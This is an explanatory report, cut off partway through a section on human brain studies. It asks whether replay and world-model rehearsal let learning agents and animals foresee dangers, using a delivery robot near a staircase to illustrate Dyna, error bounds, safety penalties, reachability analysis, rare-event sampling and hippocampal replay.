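# Replay and internal simulation in learning agents: can rehearsal reveal dangers before they occur?

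## What agents rehearse, and what it takes to foresee a danger

Some learning agents also rehearse between experiences. They store records of what happened and learn from them again, or they learn to predict the results of actions and use those predictions to simulate trying them. Engineers adopted rehearsal mainly because real trials are slow and sometimes break things. It also matters for safety, because an agent that can predict that an action will end badly does not have to try it to find out.

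A delivery robot in an office building is an example of an *agent*, a system that observes, chooses actions and is affected by the results. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, such as turning left at a particular corner when moving at a particular speed. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that measures success, such as +1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward over the long run. A *cost* is a separate number that measures harm or rule-breaking, such as 1 if the robot falls or hits someone and 0 otherwise.

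The robot once lost its grip while turning the corner beside the main staircase and slid to within a hand's breadth of the top step. It broke nothing and still delivered the parcel. A *hazard* is a state or event that causes harm, or a state from which no action can prevent harm. A fall down the stairs would be a hazard. So is sliding across the last half-metre of floor before them, because motor commands have no effect once the wheels have lost their grip.

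Designers can combine cost and reward into a single number, and early work often did. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, put a simulated creature into a 25 by 25 grid with four pursuing enemies and fifteen pieces of food. The creature received −1 for dying, +0.4 for each piece of food and 0 for anything else. Lin set the food reward below the penalty because staying alive matters more, but when the rewards are added together, three pieces of food still outweigh a death. With a separate cost, a designer can require that no number of parcels offsets a fall.

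### Replaying, varying, inventing

The robot spends the night on its charger with the slip in its log. It can do three rather different things with that record.

The simplest form of rehearsal is *replay*, which means learning again from stored records of past events. Lin gave the technique its usual name, experience replay, and defined an experience as a state, an action, the state that followed, and the reward. Earlier algorithms used each experience once and threw it away. Lin thought this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are difficult or harmful to obtain. Neuroscientists also use the word "replay" for something comparable in the brains of resting animals.

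Replay is of limited use in the staircase example because the robot did not fall, so its record shows a delivered parcel and no harm. Replaying this record a hundred times teaches the robot that the corner is safe. Lin described the same problem using an action that brings a large penalty 80% of the time and none the other 20%. If the agent has just had the lucky outcome and trains heavily on that one record, it learns to treat the action as harmless.

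To foresee a fall from a recorded near miss, the robot has to vary the record, for example by making the floor wet, the load heavier, or the speed different. The log doesn't show what would have happened in these cases, so the robot needs a *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows from an action, as its internal simulator. Running the model forward under chosen actions produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted events. A rollout that starts from the stored slip and adds ten kilos of parcels may well end with the robot falling down the stairs.

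Finally, the robot can *invent* events it has never met in any form, such as a cleaner's cable across the landing or a child running out of the lift. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2013) proposed a memory that supports the whole range of rehearsal, from replay to invention. The agent stores short fragments of experience, called clips, in a network. A new observation activates one clip, which activates another with a certain probability, and the resulting random walk mostly replays the past. But the agent also makes new clips by altering and combining old ones, so the walk can include episodes that never occurred. The agent acts in the world only when the walk reaches a clip with the right features.

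The further a rehearsal departs from the log, the more its result depends on the agent's model and the less on what happened on the floor. If the agent adds an imagined cable, the rehearsal is informative only to the extent that the model accurately predicts how cables behave.

### The Dyna loop

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions, which it can use to test alternatives and react to situations before they arise. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning. He proposed using recurrent neural networks, which keep a trace of earlier inputs, to predict what an agent would observe next, and he used the predictions to train the agent. In 2018 he and David Ha revived the scheme with agents that practised video games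 inside their own simulations.

In the same year Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, published Dyna, a design that combined acting, learning and simulated practice in one loop (Sutton, 1990, *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*). His shorter paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, gives the steps. In the version known as Dyna-Q, with the robot as the agent, the steps are as follows.

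1. **Act.** In situation x the robot takes action a, and observes the next situation y and the reward r.
2. **Learn values.** For each pair of situation and action the robot keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the long-run reward to expect after taking a in x. It moves the estimate toward what it has just seen: Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [r + γ max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)]. The maximum runs over all actions b available in y. The step size β sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.
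3. **Update the model.** The robot records that a in x led to y and r.
4. **Learn from simulated steps.** The robot picks a situation and an action, takes y and r from the model instead of from the building, and applies the formula of step 2 again. It does this k times and then returns to step 1.

Real and simulated steps go through identical arithmetic and differ only in where y and r come from.

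An example shows why the extra steps can matter for safety. Suppose the robot had gone over the edge, with the fall scored at −100. The last, slippery tile is C, where no command has any effect, so it needs only one entry in the table. The tile before it is B, where the robot can still turn away. β is 1, γ is 0.9, and every estimate starts at zero. On the first trip, the robot moves from B to C and then falls. The fall sets C to −100, but the estimate for moving from B to C remains zero because C was still at zero when the robot made that move. Without rehearsal, the robot corrects this estimate only when it next moves from B to C, and by then it can't avoid a second fall. One simulated step from B to C overnight changes the estimate to −90, and in the morning the robot turns away. If the slippery stretch is five tiles long, replay in the original order carries the penalty back one tile per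 pass. Lin recommended replaying sequences backward, which carries the penalty back through all the tiles in a single pass.

In Sutton's own test, the agent had to find its way through a maze of 6 by 9 cells that contained no dangers. The reward was +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Sutton compared k = 0, 10 and 100 simulated steps for each real one, averaging over 100 runs. With k = 100, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without simulated steps, it improved far more slowly because each trip added only one more correct move, working back from the goal. Sutton acknowledged that the task was easy, since the maze was small enough to explore completely and store in tables, and the agent always knew exactly where it was.

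Some design choices that are harmless in a maze could be dangerous near a staircase. Sutton let Dyna-Q simulate actions it had never tried, and set the model to predict zero reward and no change of position for them. With that default, a robot that has never driven off the top step would predict that doing so leaves it where it is. The standard textbook version avoids the problem by simulating only actions the agent has already taken. But then the model just returns the last recorded result, so simulated practice is little more than replay.

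Sutton also changed the maze after the agents had learned it. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, the Dyna-Q agents needed about 800 time steps to find the alternative. When he opened a shortcut and left the old path alone, only one of the three agents found it. A draft textbook chapter, *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, explains the difference. An optimistic error in the model tends to correct itself, because the agent tries to collect the predicted reward and finds none. A pessimistic error can last indefinitely. The agents' models contained no shortcut, so the more simulated practice they did, the less likely they were to step toward it.

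In a maze, optimism is the less serious error because it only leads to some wandering, but an agent that is wrongly optimistic about a wet landing learns of its mistake by falling.

The agent that did find the shortcut, Dyna-Q+, received a bonus for trying each action, proportional to the square root of the time since it last took that action. Sutton used the elapsed time as a measure of *model uncertainty*, the uncertainty in a world model that comes from having too little relevant data. An agent can respond to uncertainty by exploring or by keeping away, and Dyna-Q+ explores. If the delivery robot used the same bonus, its reward for driving at the staircase would grow with every week it avoided doing so.

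### Three uses of a world model

Dyna uses its model to improve a policy in the background. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, a later account of the design, notes that no planning comes between perception and action. Other systems consult the model when choosing an action, and some use it to examine an agent from outside. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes these uses. The distinction matters here because the uses differ in who does the rehearsing.

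**Planning at the moment of action.** *Planning* in this narrower sense means comparing the predicted results of several courses of action before taking one. As the robot approaches the corner, it runs separate rollouts for keeping its speed, slowing down and going round by the lift, then picks the best option. The agent itself does this rehearsal while it is working, using the situation it is in. Designers can add a *safety filter*, a component that checks a proposed action and replaces it if it predicts harm. The known weakness of planning is *model exploitation*, which occurs because the search picks the action with the best predicted result, and some predictions look good only because the model is wrong. If the model overestimates the grip of the tyres, a planner set to minimise travel time will favour manoeuvres that depend on that error.

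**Training a policy in rollouts.** Simulated events serve as practice, and the robot afterwards acts from its trained policy. It need not consult the model again, so it can brake at the staircase without simulating what would happen there. Wang and colleagues observe that the policy can keep the biases of the imagined experience even after the model is no longer used. A Dyna agent runs its own practice throughout its working life, whereas a developer may run all the practice before delivery and decide which corners, floors and loads the rollouts contain.

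Developers or independent examiners can also put a finished policy into a simulated building and watch what it does. The agent learns nothing from this rehearsal unless someone changes it afterwards. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such a test depends on whether the simulated conditions cover those the agent will meet in use, and on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. If a robot and a test simulator both learned from the same dry-weather logs, their predictions about the landing will match, but the match is very weak evidence that the predictions are right.

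### Four conditions for averting a hazard

Rehearsal of any of these kinds averts a hazard only if it represents the hazard, reaches it, identifies it as harmful, and changes the agent's behaviour in time. If each condition were met nine times in ten, independently of the others, rehearsal would avert about two thirds of the hazards. Wang and colleagues divide the process more finely into six stages, from data and observations through to feedback and updates, and illustrate them with a hypothetical robot near a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Several things go wrong in a row in this example, whereas one failure is enough in the staircase example.

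The world model must be able to **represent** the hazard. Suppose the robot learned its model over a dry summer, from sensors that do not register moisture. A wet landing is then *out of distribution*, unlike the data from which the model was learned, and no rollout will contain a long slide, however many the robot runs. A model can also leave out a hazard that did occur in its data. For simplicity, Lin let the action model output only the most likely result of each action. If the robot slips one time in ten, such a model predicts that it will not slip. Lin also found that food and obstacles, which stand still, were easy to predict, while predictions of the enemies' positions were often wrong even after long training. Colliding with an enemy was one of the two ways to die in that world, along with running out of energy.

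Even with an accurate model of wet floors, an agent may miss a danger because its rehearsal never simulates the wet floor by the stairs. Suppose a fall requires a wet floor, a heavy load and high speed together, and random rollouts include these independently one time in 50, one time in 20 and one time in 10. The combination comes up once in 10,000 rollouts, so a robot that runs a thousand a night will wait ten nights on average to see it. Rules that save computation can narrow the search further. Lin's planning agents simulated an action only if the policy gave it more than a 2% chance, looked one step ahead, and started only from states they had actually visited. One step ahead of tile B is tile C, which looks like any other tile until the robot has learned what follows. Replay can miss dangers too. Lin's agents drew on their latest hundred episodes and strongly favoured recent ones, so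 a slip from last winter would no longer be included.

**Recognise.** The rollout may accurately predict that the robot will go down the stairs and still score well. If reward counts only parcels and speed, and nobody has defined a safety cost, the scoring has no penalty for the fall and may even favour it for bringing the robot one floor closer to the front door. Wang and colleagues include a safety cost, alongside reward, among the quantities that a world model may predict. They also warn that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that decides which action is safe. For example, a model trained only to predict deliveries may not track how close the wheels are to the edge.

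The agent or its developers must respond to a predicted danger in time to prevent it. A robot may foresee a fall and score it as a disaster, but too late to avoid it. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 1.2 metres in the 0.8 seconds its planner needs to finish its rollouts. If the stairs were one metre away when planning began, the warning arrives during the fall. A policy trained in rollouts has until the next working day, because training must change it before the robot takes that corner again. Later training must not undo that change. When developers do the testing, people have to respond. They may have a recorded rollout in which the robot goes over the top step, but the landing stays just as dangerous until they retrain the policy, lower the speed limit or put up a gate.

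## What theory promises when the internal model is imperfect

The robot's world model will never match the building exactly. Researchers have proved several results about agents that rehearse in inexact models, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold at the top of a staircase.

### How small errors add up

A common measure of a model's error is *total variation*, the largest gap between the model's probability for any event and the true probability. If the model gives a slip a 2% chance, the true chance is 3%, and the two otherwise agree, the total variation is 0.01. Let ε be the largest total variation over all situations and actions.

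If the building and the model run side by side under the same policy, with their chance events matched as closely as possible, the two runs separate with probability at most ε at each step, and so with probability at most Hε over H steps. Until they separate, a fall happens in both or in neither, so the model's predicted chance of a fall is off by at most Hε. With ε = 0.01 and H = 50 this limit is 0.5, so when the model predicts no chance of a fall, the calculation guarantees only that the true chance is at most one half.

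Adding up the error from each step slightly overstates the total, because two runs can separate only once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tracks the overlap between the two sets of predictions. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap remains after each step, so the largest possible error is 1 − (1 − ε)^H, or 0.395 for the same numbers. This bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because the paper constructs a case that reaches it, with one good state and one bad state. In one version, an agent in the good state stays there forever, and in the other it moves to the bad state with a small fixed probability at each step. This worst case is quite ordinary where hazards are concerned. A model that leaves out a 1% chance of slipping is an example, and Lin's creature used a model that left out unlikely outcomes by design.

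The general result of this kind is the *simulation lemma*, published by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, which bounds the error in a policy's predicted long-run reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount γ, and a model that predicts rewards correctly, the error is at most γε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 99. No policy can be worth more than 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing in this case. Lobel and Parr's formula reduces the bound to just under 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result as a reason to change what a model is trained to predict accurately, since sharper analysis can do little more to tighten the bound.

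Comparing two plans is harder than judging one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) argues that an agent is sure to pick the better of two plans only if the true gap between them is more than twice the error in each prediction. With an error of 0.395, one plan would have to be safer than the other by more than 79 percentage points. Planners also tend to choose plans that look good because of the model's mistakes. A later section covers this problem, called model exploitation.

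Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the lemma in reverse to work out how accurate a model must be. To know the chance of harm over the next n steps to within ε, an agent needs one-step predictions with errors of at most ε/n. Knowing it to within five percentage points over 50 steps therefore requires an error of at most 0.001 per step. They also calculate how much experience is enough to reach a given accuracy in a world small enough to store as a table. For a floor of 100 tiles with four possible moves, an error of 0.001 and 95% confidence, their formula gives nearly 100 billion tries of each move on each tile. That is the worst case, and real learners should manage with far fewer. Still, the formula counts actual tries and exempts only moves that the policy almost never makes, so a robot would have to drive off the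 top step to learn an accurate model of doing so.

The requirement is less severe if errors count only where the agent goes. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had a language model manage two people assembling desk lamps in Cairo, then built a simulation of the job. They prove a form of the simulation lemma that weights the model's error in each situation by how often the agent reaches it in the real environment. By this measure, errors in the robot's model of the staircase don't matter as long as the robot never goes there. But rehearsal often changes the policy, and a new policy may take the robot to places where nobody has checked the model.

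Total variation is of little use when actions have exact, repeatable results. If the model predicts that the robot will stop 40.0 cm from the edge and it stops at 40.1 cm, the total variation is 1, its maximum, because the predicted and actual outcomes are not identical. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures errors as distances instead. Its bound holds only if small differences between states grow slowly. At γ = 0.99, the distance between two nearby states must grow by no more than about 1% per step, and by less if the policy itself reacts to the difference. A robot on open carpet may well meet this condition, but one at the top of a staircase may not, because a centimetre can determine whether it stops or falls.

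### A penalty large enough to rule out falling

These bounds are much more useful over short horizons. Over ten steps with ε = 0.001, the error is at most 0.01. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) gives a guarantee for dangers that an agent can avoid by looking only a short way ahead. To avoid a pedestrian, for example, a driver needs to look ahead only as long as the car takes to stop.

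In the scheme of Thomas and colleagues, an engineer lists the harmful states, such as lying at the foot of the stairs, but does not have to list the states that lead there. A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not itself harmful but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to harm, as with the slippery tile C in the earlier example. A safe action leads to a state that is neither harmful nor irrecoverable. Thomas and colleagues assume that an agent entering any irrecoverable state will reach a harmful one within H steps.

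The rewards are then changed so that an agent that reaches a harmful state, where it stays for ever, receives −C at every step. C has to be large enough that any safe action is worth more than any unsafe one, so the derivation compares the two in the case least favourable to safety.

At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action collects the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and −C from then on. Its discounted total is

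[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

An agent that takes a safe action can avoid harm for ever. At worst it earns the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, for a total of

r_min / (1 − γ).

Requiring the unsafe total to be smaller and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H = 10. This small penalty is enough because it never ends, so its discounted total cancels ten steps of the highest reward. For H = 500, C must exceed about 151, because discounting reduces harm 500 steps away to less than 1% of its weight. A designer can in principle set C that high, but the agent must also predict the harm, and at ε = 0.01 the possible error over 500 steps is above 0.99.

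In Lin's grid, the reward for three pieces of food outweighed the penalty for dying. The formula gives how large the penalty must be to prevent this, even when a single number combines reward and harm.

So far the agent has known exactly what its actions do. In Thomas and colleagues' analysis of learned models, the model predicts a set of possible next states, and it is *calibrated* if the true next state is always in the set. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set. If the model is calibrated, these pessimistic values are never higher than the true ones. The true value of an unsafe action is below r_min/(1 − γ), so any action whose pessimistic value reaches that level must be safe. With rewards from 0 to 1, the level is zero, and any action whose pessimistic value is not negative is safe.

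If the model can't predict the landing precisely, the sets of states it predicts have to be wide. The worst state in each set is then likely to be a fall, in which case no action passes and the theorem guarantees nothing about what the agent does next. Thomas and colleagues think it plausible that some action will pass in states the agent has already stored.

The guarantee needs all of the following:

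- An action always has the same result in the same state.
- The engineer's list of harmful states is complete.
- Harm follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state, and the designer has set C for an H at least that long.
- Rewards stay between known limits.
- The agent starts where at least one safe action exists.
- It computes the values of its actions exactly.
- The model's set contains the true next state for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried.

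Most of the difficulty comes from the last assumption, that the model is never wrong about what is possible. No amount of checking against the log can confirm this.

The assumption that actions have fixed results also excludes cases such as a floor on which the robot slips one time in ten. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes. They call an action irrecoverable if even the best later behaviour leaves a probability of harm of at least p, and they assume that harm then arrives within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards from 0 to 1, a suitable penalty exists only if qγ^H is larger than p. But they also note that q cannot exceed p, and γ^H is below 1, so qγ^H is always smaller than p and no suitable penalty exists. The underlying problem is the cutoff at p. If p is 10%, an action with a 9.99% risk counts as safe. However large the penalty, two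 actions on either side of the cutoff can be so close in risk that the ordinary reward decides between them.

The guarantee also does not cover the program that Thomas and colleagues ran in their experiments, which are discussed in the section on simulated benchmarks. That program averages the predictions of several models instead of taking the worst one, because the worst-case rule made the agent too cautious to explore.

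### Computing which states are already lost

With a large enough penalty, an agent avoids irrecoverable states without having a list of them. *Reachability analysis* produces such a list by starting with the set of harmful states and adding every state from which all available actions lead into the set. It repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add.

Suppose the robot is driving straight at the stairs at up to 3 tiles per step, and braking lowers its speed by one before it moves. At speed 3 with one free tile ahead, braking still carries it two tiles and over the edge, so the first pass adds this state to the set. It also adds speeds 2 and 3 with no free tiles. At speed 3 with two free tiles, braking keeps the robot on the landing for one more step but leaves it at speed 2 with no free tiles. That state is already in the set, so the second pass adds speed 3 with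 two free tiles. The third pass adds nothing, since with three free tiles the robot can still stop even at speed 3.

A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can miss states that lead to harm beyond that range. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this in their 2023 paper with a robot that looks two squares ahead. It avoids one vat of acid but cannot detect that a conveyor belt leads to another. Reachability analysis does not have this limit because it works backward from the harm for as many passes as necessary.

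When outcomes involve chance, the analysis assigns each state the lowest probability of harm that any policy could achieve from there. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses these probabilities in a safety filter. The filter allows an action if a backup policy, taking over immediately afterwards, could keep the risk within that step's allowance. The allowances must not add up to more than the total risk the designer accepts, so a 1% total split evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.01% for each. If the designer knows the true probabilities of all outcomes, the filter keeps the risk within the limit from the start of training. If the agent has to estimate them, the guarantee becomes statistical. For the version that uses neural networks, the guarantee holds only if the model is correctly calibrated.

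The computation also grows with the number of states. Six measured quantities with 100 possible values each make a trillion states, so researchers who work with physical robots often learn an approximation instead.

Reachability analysis gives exact answers about the model, but they hold for the building only where the model is accurate. If the model's braking data came from dry tiles, the analysis will class speed 3 with three free tiles as recoverable, but on a wet landing the robot may go over the edge from that state.

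### How many rollouts a rare event takes

An agent that samples rollouts at random finds dangers only by chance. If a fall has probability p in each rollout, then the probability of at least one fall in N independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1 in 10,000, this reaches 95% at N = 29,956, or roughly 3/p. The robot that runs a thousand rollouts a night takes ten nights on average to encounter its wet, heavy, fast corner, but needs about a month for a 95% chance of encountering it.

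The same arithmetic limits how much a clean record can show. A thousand rollouts without a fall establish with 95% confidence only that the chance of a fall per rollout is below about 1 in 330. The method in Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 paper needs about 3,000 rollouts to estimate the chance of harm to within five percentage points, but that many rollouts will miss a 1-in-10,000 event 74% of the time. Estimating the probability of such an event with a relative standard error of 10% takes far more rollouts, about a million.

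The usual remedy is *importance sampling*. The agent draws its rollouts from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which harm is common. To correct for this, it weights each harmful rollout by its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal.

In the corner example, the floor is wet one time in 50, the load is heavy one time in 20 and the speed is high one time in 10. If the proposal makes each of them happen half the time, all three coincide in one rollout out of eight, and 23 rollouts give a 95% chance of seeing the combination. Each rollout with the combination has a weight of 0.0001/0.125, or 0.0008. If the robot falls every time the three coincide, a thousand rollouts produce about 125 falls, and the estimated probability of a fall is 125 × 0.0008 / 1,000, which is the correct 1 in 10,000.

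The gain depends on knowing roughly where the danger is. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states the basic condition that the proposal must be able to produce every kind of failure. In practice, it must also produce each kind often enough. Suppose a designer is so sure about the wet corner that she sets the probabilities of a wet floor, a heavy load and a high speed to 99% each. Ordinary conditions, with a dry floor, a light load and a low speed, then appear about once in a million rollouts. If the robot sometimes trips over a carpet edge under ordinary conditions, the estimate will almost always miss those falls. If one does appear, its weight of about 838,000 badly distorts the average. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem, called under-coverage, in the search for rare harmful outputs from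 language models, and notes that it can occur even when the proposal makes harmful outputs more frequent overall.

Some methods adjust the proposal as they go, moving it toward the failures they have found, and can miss the others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that, in a test problem with three separate failure regions, an existing method missed the third region and got the failure probability wrong. A proposal that sampled farther from the known failures did better. The method in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead draws a fixed share of the samples from the ordinary distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10.

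Importance sampling finds rare failures faster, but only those the internal model can generate. If the model cannot generate a long slide on a wet floor, changing the proposal distribution will not make it do so.

### What the data cannot settle

Suppose the robot's log contains a million moves, and in none of them did it cross the glass panel in the landing floor. The log is equally likely whether the panel would hold the robot's weight or break, so any learning method will arrive at the same model and the same policy in either case, even after another million moves on carpet. If the policy crosses the panel, the robot falls if the glass is weak. If the policy goes round, the robot wastes time on every trip if the glass is strong.

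An agent can determine whether the glass will hold only by using something from outside the log, such as a law of physics, a warning from the engineer or an assumption that new surfaces behave like familiar ones. A designer may already have chosen one of these without noticing. For example, Sutton's default that an untried action changes nothing amounts to assuming that the glass will hold.

Assuming that a pattern will continue works well in most places, even though no log covers the future. A robot is right to expect the next carpet tile to behave like the last thousand, so one could fairly object that the argument would count against all prediction. But hazards are often found where a regular pattern stops. The floor is level and firm right up to the top step of a staircase, and a model that extends the pattern by one more tile wrongly predicts more floor.

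An agent can also keep track of what it has never tried and avoid it. The wide prediction sets of Thomas and colleagues encourage this. The agent then misses some useful routes and is still exposed to dangers that look familiar. For example, a robot without a moisture sensor can't tell the wet landing from the dry one it has crossed many times.

Ahmed and Khalil separate this problem from ordinary lack of data by dividing a simulator's error into three parts. Bias is the simulator's departure from facts it has. Estimation error comes from having seen something too few times. For example, technicians in Cairo missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, and Ahmed and Khalil calculate that it would take about 65 cases to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. Coverage error concerns situations that nobody has observed, and it falls only when someone observes them. They state that none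 of their checks measures coverage error. They could show only how often the simulation relied on what the workers had seen. Among log entries that named a business, between two thirds and three quarters named only businesses that the project had dealt with.

Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the average may leave out the situations that matter. Wang and colleagues also warn against inferring safety from average accuracy.

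### Must a capable agent have a world model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that seems somewhat reassuring: an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its surroundings, whether or not anyone built one into it. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover the model.

The method relies on either-or goals. The examiner asks the robot to cross the wet tile 100 times and either slip at most k times or slip more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these goals, and a competent robot picks the one it is more likely to achieve. If it slips one time in ten, it will choose "more than k" when k is 5 and "at most k" when k is 15. The choice changes near k = 10, and the examiner infers the slip rate from that point.

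Suppose the agent can handle any goal with up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered model is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The agent's internal model has to become more accurate as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover one from its choices. In an experiment, they recovered models from agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered models still fell at the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

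*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that an agent can only partly observe, although the recovered model is less accurate.

None of this shows that the model covers hazards. Both versions of the theorem assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under that assumption, a robot that falls down the stairs can always get back to the top, so the theorem excludes fatal falls and any other permanent harm.

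Rare events are a problem even in worlds that meet the assumption. With n = 101 and a perfect agent, the formula gives an error of at most 0.04 for a slip that happens one time in ten, which is accurate enough to be useful. For a slip that happens one time in 10,000, the limit is 0.0014, fourteen times the true probability, so the agent's model could omit the slip entirely. To bring this limit below the slip's probability, the agent would have to master goals with about 20,000 subgoals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not need to learn low-probability transitions.

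The theorem also assumes an unusual kind of competence. To recover what happens at the top step, the examiner needs a robot that is good at goals such as driving at the step a hundred times. If the robot is good only at delivering parcels, the theorem implies nothing about how its internal model represents the stairs.

Richens and colleagues see a benefit for safety, because people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. They add that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, people might be able to infer an accurate slip rate from a robot's choices even if the robot never runs a rollout before it takes the corner.

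## Replay and threat in animal and human brains

An agent's choices can show what it knows about a danger without showing whether it rehearsed the danger first. In animals, researchers can record brain activity in the seconds before a choice, and that activity sometimes looks very much like a rollout.

These recordings rely on *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory and navigation. Each place cell fires when the animal is in a particular spot, so a rat's place cells fire one after another as it runs along a corridor. When the rat later rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire in sequence again, but much faster. Neuroscientists call this *hippocampal replay*.

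### Reading a path from firing cells

To detect replay, researchers record dozens of place cells while a rat runs and note where each cell fires. They then divide a recording made while the rat is still into slices of about 20 milliseconds and work out which position best matches the firing in each slice. They count a series of positions as replay if it forms a clearer path than would be expected by chance, based on shuffled data. Most of these events occur during *sharp-wave ripples*, bursts of synchronised activity that typically last about a tenth of a second.

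Davidson, Kloosterman and Wilson (2009) recorded rats on a track about ten metres long and found that replay moved along it at roughly 8 metres per second, some 15 to 20 times as fast as the rats ran. At that speed, replaying the whole track would take little more than a second.

Replay can run forward or backward. According to *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*, a 2019 review, researchers first found replay in sleep, where it followed the original order. Foster and Wilson later recorded rats running back and forth between two reward sites and found that place cells tended to fire in reverse order during pauses. This happened after just one lap on a new track. Diba and Buzsáki found reverse replay mostly at the end of a run and forward replay mostly before one. Reverse replay after an outcome resembles Lin's advice to replay sequences backward.

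Some replay follows routes the animal has never taken. Gupta and colleagues (2010), in *Hippocampal replay is not a simple function of experience*, had rats run a maze with a left and a right loop. Some replayed sequences joined parts of the two loops into a path no rat had run. The rats also replayed a loop they had not visited for more than ten minutes, and they replayed a loop more often when they rarely visited it.

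Replay can also join things other than places. *The hippocampus contributes to retroactive stimulus associations during trace fear conditioning* describes an experiment in which animals learned that two cues went together, and then that one of them led to a reward. During ripples, cells representing the reward fired with cells representing the other cue, in a sequence the animals had never experienced. An animal would need to combine separate experiences in this way to foresee a new danger, much as the delivery robot has to combine a familiar corner with a wet floor. However, neither experiment involved danger.

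### Rats that stop before a shock zone

*Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval* (Wu, Haggerty and colleagues, 2017) is the study closest to this report's question. Rats explored a straight track with a light half and a dark half, and at first they strongly preferred the dark. They then received two mild foot shocks at the dark end. When Wu and colleagues put them back on the track, the rats walked toward the shock zone, stopped, and turned around before entering it. During the pause, place cells for the shock zone fired even though the rat was outside it. They fired at the end of a replay that ran from the rat's current position into the zone.

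We would hope to see this in an agent that simulates an action before deciding against it. *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, a review, points out that the rats replayed a path they then avoided, so replay can inform a choice without dictating it. But the result is a correlation, because Wu and colleagues observed replay before the rats turned back and did not test whether the rats would have walked on without it.

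Replay may have gone to the shock zone simply because the rats had been there often. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) simulates the experiment on a track of 20 positions, the last two of which deliver a shock. The simulated rat runs 30 laps, with extra weight on the dark half because the real rats spent more time there. It then receives a single shock, replays 20 sequences of ten steps each, and runs nine more laps in the light half. Replay enters the shock zone because of the earlier visits, without any special mechanism for seeking out danger, and still teaches the simulated rat to avoid the zone. The model does not try to explain where on the track Wu's rats replayed the path or how often.

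In another task, rats learned to avoid arms of a maze where they received punishment. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) reports that some place cells changed their preferred spots as the rats learned, and that these cells' participation in ripples and replay increased more than that of stable cells. Both kinds of cell had preferred spots all along the arms, so location alone does not explain the difference. The finding suggests that replay helps store what a rat has learned about danger, but it is again a correlation.

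In both experiments the rats had already suffered the punishment. Neither shows an animal anticipating a harm that it has never met.

### People choosing between dangerous paths

Researchers rarely have electrodes in a human hippocampus, so most human studies use *magnetoencephalography*, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Participants first look at a set of pictures while a program learns to recognise the brain's response to each one. Participants then learn routes made of these pictures. If the responses reappear in the order of a route while the pictures are off the screen, the researchers count it as replay.

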